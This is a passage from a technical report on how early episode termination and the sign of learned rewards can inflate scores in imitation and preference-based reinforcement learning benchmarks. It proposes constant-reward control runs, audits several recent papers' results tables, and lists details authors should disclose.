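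Another of their experiments avoids the problem by using one dataset for several goals. They recorded 1,000 random CartPole episodes, all 200 steps long, in a version where a fallen pole doesn't end the episode. They then used preferences to teach three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Steps per episode in the data | Steps per episode after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
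| Spinning it anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

A bias in the recordings might favour one of these behaviours, but it couldn't favour both directions of spin, so the difference must come from the preferences. Similarly, only an algorithm that uses its demonstrations can pass both EarlyTerm tasks.

### The control for a recorded dataset

An offline control costs less than one in a live environment because it needs no new data.

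1. Before training, plot each recording's true return against its length. If longer recordings score higher, or successful ones end early, length contains information about the task.
2. Keep the dataset, algorithm and settings of the tested run, and replace the learned reward with zero, a positive constant, a negative constant and random numbers. Centre the random numbers on zero. Numbers between 0 and 1, as Li and colleagues used, average 0.5 and so include a positive constant.
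3. Train on the true reward too, as with a live control, and run behavioural cloning to see how much copying alone achieves.
4. Treat terminal transitions the same way in every run. If any run has the falls deleted, they all should.
5. Tune every run equally, without looking at the true return if the tested method is supposed to work without it.

Li and colleagues used true scores to choose settings for each wrong reward, with only two seeds per setting. That was reasonable for showing what pessimism can do, but it gives the control some information about the task. Choosing settings from two seeds can also mislead. One setting for PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, averaged 101.1 on its two tuning seeds but 58.8 on ten new ones.

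They also propose a measure of how far a dataset is biased towards good behaviour:

bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

J* is the estimated best return, and J_worst is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. The measure is infinite if J_worst equals J*. With J* set to 100, ATAC's results give a value of 11.8 for Hopper medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert.

Someone testing a learned reward needs the highest control score instead, because a single uninformative reward that works is enough to undermine the result. On Hopper medium-replay, random rewards scored 77.2, which leaves a learned reward much less room for improvement than the 48.1 scored by the worst wrong reward would suggest. This matters especially for rewards learned from clips of equal length. Their additive constant is arbitrary, so a reward model that learned nothing else could still behave like one of these controls.

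Some recent papers account for this problem. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports scores for training with the true reward and with a reward of zero on every task in its offline experiments, using IQL throughout. It gives two reasons why an offline score may be a poor measure of the reward's quality. With expert recordings, the algorithm mostly copies the data regardless of the reward, and with purely random recordings, it may be hard to train a good policy at all.

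*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) changes the data instead, running its main tests on the DeepMind Control Suite explicitly to avoid the survival instinct in D4RL. The recordings come from an agent that explored without a task reward, so they contain fewer expert movements to copy. Episodes have a fixed length, so a fall can't provide a signal by ending one early. A zero-reward run is still a useful check, because exploration may favour some behaviours over others.

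## Judging a published result

Readers usually can't rerun a paper's experiments, but they can often work out from the text and code how much the episode endings could have helped. This comes up often. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, list CartPole, MountainCar, Ant, Humanoid and Atari games as the most common benchmarks for imitation learning, and by default an episode can end early in every one of them. (Their own complaint is a different one, that agents face the same conditions in testing as in training.)

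### What to look up, in order

1. Find the environment's full name and version. "Hopper" alone could mean any of several Gymnasium versions, or the DeepMind Control Suite's hopper, which has fixed-length episodes and a different reward. Without a version, it isn't safe to compare the scores with another paper's. Comparisons within the paper can still be sound if the researchers ran every method themselves.

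2. Check whether falling ended the episode during training, and what the time limit was. If the paper doesn't mention termination, the researchers probably kept the defaults, so falls ended the episode for every running robot except HalfCheetah. The learner then had access to the leak, but that doesn't show how much of the score came from it.

3. Find the formula for the learned reward and work out its sign. A description in words may not be enough. *LocoMuJoCo* describes its GAIL reward as the "log-discriminator output", which is negative if it means log D but can take either sign if it means the network's raw output. The formula in the original GAIL paper doesn't settle the matter, because implementations differ, so the code is the place to look. Until the sign is known, a ranking of methods on variable-length episodes could be a ranking of signs, though it could also be perfectly sound.

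4. See what value the training code gives to a finished episode, and whether it treats running out of time differently from falling. If the paper doesn't say, the usual treatment is a value of zero after a termination, which lets the reward's sign affect episode length. With fixed-length episodes only the time limit matters.

5. Look for a control run with a constant, zero or untrained reward. If there isn't one, the size of the leak is unknown, and it may be small. A control from another paper gives a rough idea if the environment and learning algorithm match.

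6. Check whether the score separates survival from the rest of the task. If the paper gives only a return, subtract the largest possible survival bonus. Whatever remains must have come from something else, usually moving forward. A return below that maximum doesn't prove the robot stood still, because it may have run well and then fallen.

Normalised scores should also be compared with the score of the paper's own expert, which may not be 100. In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the demonstrations score 88 on HalfCheetah and 117 on Ant. A method that scores 90 on both has therefore beaten its expert on HalfCheetah but fallen well short of it on Ant.

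Sometimes the sign of the reward contains knowledge about the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes how agents with positive rewards avoid finishing robot-arm tasks that end on success. The paper calculates an upper bound on the learned reward and subtracts it, so that the reward is always negative. This makes sense if the goal is a working robot, but the knowledge that finishing is good came from the researchers, not the demonstrations.

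### Eight recent papers

The eight papers below cover the main kinds of method, but they are not a full survey, so they can't show how common any practice is.

Four of the papers study adversarial imitation: *SD2AIL*, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), and the reward-formula search by Chirra and colleagues. *Beyond-Expert Performance* presents ILDE, a method designed to outperform the expert it imitates. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a distribution of rewards instead of a single value. In *PROF* (2025), a language model writes the reward function as code. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines preferences and demonstrations in a method called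 LEOPARD. *PrefMoE* (2026) learns from preferences about recorded episodes.

The last column lists the most useful thing to check next. A detail missing from the table may still be in a paper's appendix or code.

| Paper | Robots | Details disclosed | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SD2AIL* | Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 1, 4 or 16 expert episodes; the expert's return; raw returns; 5 seeds | average episode length |
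| Chirra and colleagues | Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Reacher | robot episodes fixed at 1,000 steps; every reward formula; normalised scores; 16 seeds | rankings on the Atari-style games, where length varies |
| *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees* | Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid | 64 expert episodes; raw returns; 3 seeds | how long the Humanoid stays up |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hopper, Walker2d, Reacher, HumanoidStandup | 4 expert episodes; every reward formula; raw returns; 10 seeds | version, fall rule and episode length |
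| *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | the penalties in the hidden score | how often the robot leans too far |
| *PROF* | Hopper, Walker2d | the prompts given to the language model | results without the task description |
| Brown and colleagues | Ant, HalfCheetah | version 4 of both; Ant's termination switched off; 1,000 steps; raw returns; 16 seeds | score of an Ant that sends no motor commands |
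| *PrefMoE* | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | D4RL dataset names; source of the preferences; normalised scores | zero-reward scores on the same datasets |

Brown and colleagues' settings are the easiest to check because the settings are listed for each task. They fixed the episode length in all four of their tasks. In Lunar Lander, for instance, the episode now continues after a crash, and the agent loses 1 point at every later step.

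LEOPARD's Ant results show why a low baseline matters even without a leak. An Ant that stayed within the height limits for 1,000 steps without using its motors would earn about 1,000 points. LEOPARD scored 2,630 with preferences and demonstrations together, so its robot must have moved forward. The two baselines never scored above 150 with any settings, which is less than the motionless Ant would earn, so beating them isn't much of a test. The comparison using demonstrations alone is more informative, with 3,000 for LEOPARD and 1,780 for the best baseline.

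A single paper can contain both strong and weak comparisons. Chirra and colleagues fixed the episode length in their robot tasks, so the sign of a reward formula can't explain any ranking there. Fixing it in the miniature Atari games made performance much worse, so they left it variable, and sign could affect those rankings. They also used one of those games in their search for a new formula, and this may have favoured a reward that encourages survival. However, the formula also did well on the robot tasks, where encouraging survival can't help.

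*PROF* provides some of the information about the task as text. The Hopper prompt includes the goal of hopping forward, the positive rewards for forward movement, and the height and angle limits beyond which the robot is "unhealthy" and the episode ends. A language model could write a decent reward function from that description alone. The scores therefore don't measure what can be inferred from demonstrations, though this isn't a design flaw, because the method is meant to use written descriptions. A control would give the language model the same prompt without demonstrations.

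The penalties in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* make survival a less reliable way to score. Whenever the Hopper leans more than 0.1 radians, each step has a 10% chance of losing 50 points, an average loss of 5 points per step. Hopper's default fall rule allows a lean of up to 0.2 radians. A robot that balanced at 0.15 radians for 1,000 steps would therefore collect a survival bonus of 1,000 points but lose about 5,000 to penalties. The whole bonus would still go to a robot that balanced upright.

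*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees* reports its clearest lead over other methods on Humanoid, where each step of survival is worth 5 points. Its robot may have run better than the others or only stayed up longer, and with only three seeds, one good run could account for much of the difference. *PrefMoE* uses the Hopper medium-replay dataset, on which Li and colleagues' algorithm scored 77 with random rewards. Their algorithm was different, so that score is a reason for caution but can't replace a control that runs *PrefMoE*'s own algorithm with random rewards.

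### One table worked through

Zhao and colleagues compare three methods, all trained with PPO. VAIL is a version of GAIL that limits how much information the discriminator can use. GIRIL trains a model on the demonstrations to predict the next state, then rewards the agent for transitions that the model predicts badly. ILDE's reward is the sum of VAIL's reward, GIRIL's reward and a bonus for visiting unusual states. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over ten seeds.

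| Task | VAIL | GIRIL | ILDE | Survival bonus for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,264 ± 783 | 1,447 ± 273 | 1,878 ± 690 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 879 ± 825 | 997 ± 575 | 998 ± 694 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −499 ± 183 | −60 ± 24 | −51 ± 15 | none |

The last column is this report's addition. It assumes the defaults because Zhao and colleagues don't give a version or a fall rule for these experiments. They also don't give the expert's return on these tasks.

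On Hopper, a robot could get ILDE's return of 1,878 by staying up for the whole episode and moving forward at 0.88 metres per second, in which case the survival bonus would supply 53 per cent of the return. It could also get that return by hopping at 2.4 metres per second, like the *SD2AIL* expert, and falling after about 550 steps, in which case the bonus would supply 29 per cent. The average episode length would show which is closer to what happened.

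On Walker2d, no method's average beats standing still. GIRIL and ILDE average 997 and 998, but their standard deviations are too large for a robot that learned only to stand. If every ILDE run had scored between 0 and 1,000, an average of 998 would limit the standard deviation to less than 50. The actual figure is 694, so some runs must have scored well above 1,000 by walking forward, while in others the robot fell early.

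The spread also makes the ranking uncertain. On Walker2d, ILDE leads GIRIL by only 1 point, so they are effectively tied. On Hopper, ILDE leads GIRIL by 431 points (standard error about 235) and VAIL by 614 (standard error about 330), and both gaps are a little under two standard errors.

The size of the rewards might explain these rankings, but their sign can't, because every term in all three rewards is zero or positive. Suppose VAIL's discriminator recognises the agent easily and outputs D = 0.01. The reward is then 0.01 per step, and with γ = 0.99 a robot that could stay up for ever loses only about 1 point by falling. If ILDE's extra terms add an average of 0.5 per step, the robot loses about 51 points by falling. ILDE may therefore give the robot a stronger incentive to stay up, whether or not its extra terms provide useful information about walking. Adding a constant equal to the average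 of ILDE's extra terms to VAIL's reward would test this.

Reacher is evidence that survival doesn't fully explain the results. The arm can't end its episode early, so a positive reward doesn't help, yet GIRIL and ILDE still beat VAIL by more than 400 points. ILDE's advantage over GIRIL is much less certain than their advantage over VAIL.

The ranking would have been easier to misread if the table had included a method with a negative reward. In Wang's experiments, the negative reward log D scored zero on Hopper and Walker2d, while GAIL's usual formula matched the expert. If the table had included log D, all three of Zhao and colleagues' methods would probably have beaten it by a wide margin, mostly because of the sign of its reward.

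Zhao and colleagues' main claim is that ILDE averaged 5.33 times the expert's score on six Atari games. Their experts scored 1,918 on Beam Rider and 6,246 on Q\*bert. In the D-REX experiments, agents trained on +1 at every step scored 5,584 and 17,074 on the same games, so beating the experts on these two games may not require any demonstrations, though the training setups differ and the comparison is rough. ILDE scored far higher than those constant-reward agents, with 11,453 and 70,566, but its average on Beam Rider was exactly the same with its adversarial imitation reward removed. Zhao and colleagues usefully acknowledge that their results are partly due to games whose scores reward the search for novelty.

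### The case for keeping variable-length episodes

Researchers who keep the default rules can reasonably argue, among other things, that survival alone can't produce a score close to the expert's. This is true on Hopper, where *SD2AIL* reports a return of 3,441, far more than the survival bonus can provide. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues combined ILDE with another imitation algorithm and averaged 3,373 on Hopper-v3 from a single demonstration. The robots in both cases learned to hop, though termination may have made the gait easier to discover.

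The same combination averaged only 814 on Ant-v3, which is less than an Ant could earn by standing still. The defence doesn't work for scores in that range. It is also weak on Humanoid, where the survival bonus can supply most of the expert's return.

Training every method in the same environment doesn't by itself make their ranking fair, because some methods benefit more from a leak than others. Behavioural cloning can't exploit it, and when rewards are negative, a rule that ends the episode on a fall encourages falling. Even the treatment of terminal states can change a ranking, as Orsini and colleagues found when they added an absorbing state. The comparison is fairer for methods such as Zhao and colleagues' three, which use the same learning algorithm and have rewards of the same sign, but even a fair ranking doesn't show how much any method learned from the demonstrations.

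Claims about learning speed need the same care. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees* reports that its method needed about 60,000 steps on Hopper, while a competing method needed 210,000. The gap could come from a better model of the robot's dynamics or from a reward that leads the robot to stay upright earlier in training.

Real robots have to stop when they fall, as defenders also point out, but the learning code doesn't have to treat the stop as the end of all future reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies robots that a human expert can halt with an emergency stop. In one experiment, the researchers set the reward used for fine-tuning to zero and recorded each stop as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, but at the expense of the task, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers now record each stop as a truncation, and the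 robot still halts.

Ending episodes early also lets an agent learn from fewer steps, because the training data leave out states it can't recover from. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025) gives this reason for ending episodes early. Its simulated animals copy recorded movements, and an episode ends when the body strays too far from the recording in position, orientation or joint angles. This is better than a hand-written fall rule because most of the information in the ending comes from the demonstration itself. But it makes a control run with a constant reward harder to interpret. The agent would learn to follow the recording, since that is how it survives, so a high control score would not be a sign of leakage.

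Researchers can also choose behaviours that the usual episode endings don't favour. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people used 616 preferences to teach the two-legged Walker to do the splits, and 1,032 to teach the Hopper to do a double backflip. Hopper's default rule ends the episode once the torso leans more than 11 degrees, so a policy that had learned only to avoid that ending would never flip. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates users who place different weights on energy use, posture and regularity of gait. Ending the episode when the robot falls may help with posture, but it can't teach a policy how each user weighs the three.

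### What authors should disclose

A paper that keeps variable-length episodes should give:

- the environment's version, any changed settings, and the time limits used in training and in scoring
- every condition that ends an episode, and how often the expert's own episodes ended that way
- the reward formula as the learning algorithm receives it, after any rescaling, with its possible range
- the value given to a finished episode, and the treatment of episodes that ran out of time
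- the scores of a positive and a negative constant reward, tuned as carefully as the method itself, with the control-adjusted score beside the ordinary one
- average episode length, speed and number of falls, with the survival bonus listed separately
- any other description of the task that reaches the learner, such as a prompt

A paper can report most of this briefly. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (2026), a paper on ordinary reinforcement learning, covers much of it in one short appendix section. It names Hopper-v5 and Walker2d-v5, states that an episode ends after 250 steps or when the robot leaves the healthy region, and lists the parts of the score with their weights, which are a survival bonus, forward speed and a penalty for motor effort. A reader can see from this that survival alone earns at most 250 points.

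Separate measures can also mislead, so it helps to describe what the robot did. Shah and colleagues scored their hopper with a reward that drops to zero whenever its torso leaves a narrow band of heights. The robot hopped upright in all ten evaluations, but in some it hopped at the wrong height and scored nothing.

The constant-reward scores belong in the main results table, next to the methods they qualify. According to the imitation documentation, authors should disclose this kind of leak prominently, and someone who reads only the table won't see a sentence in an appendix.
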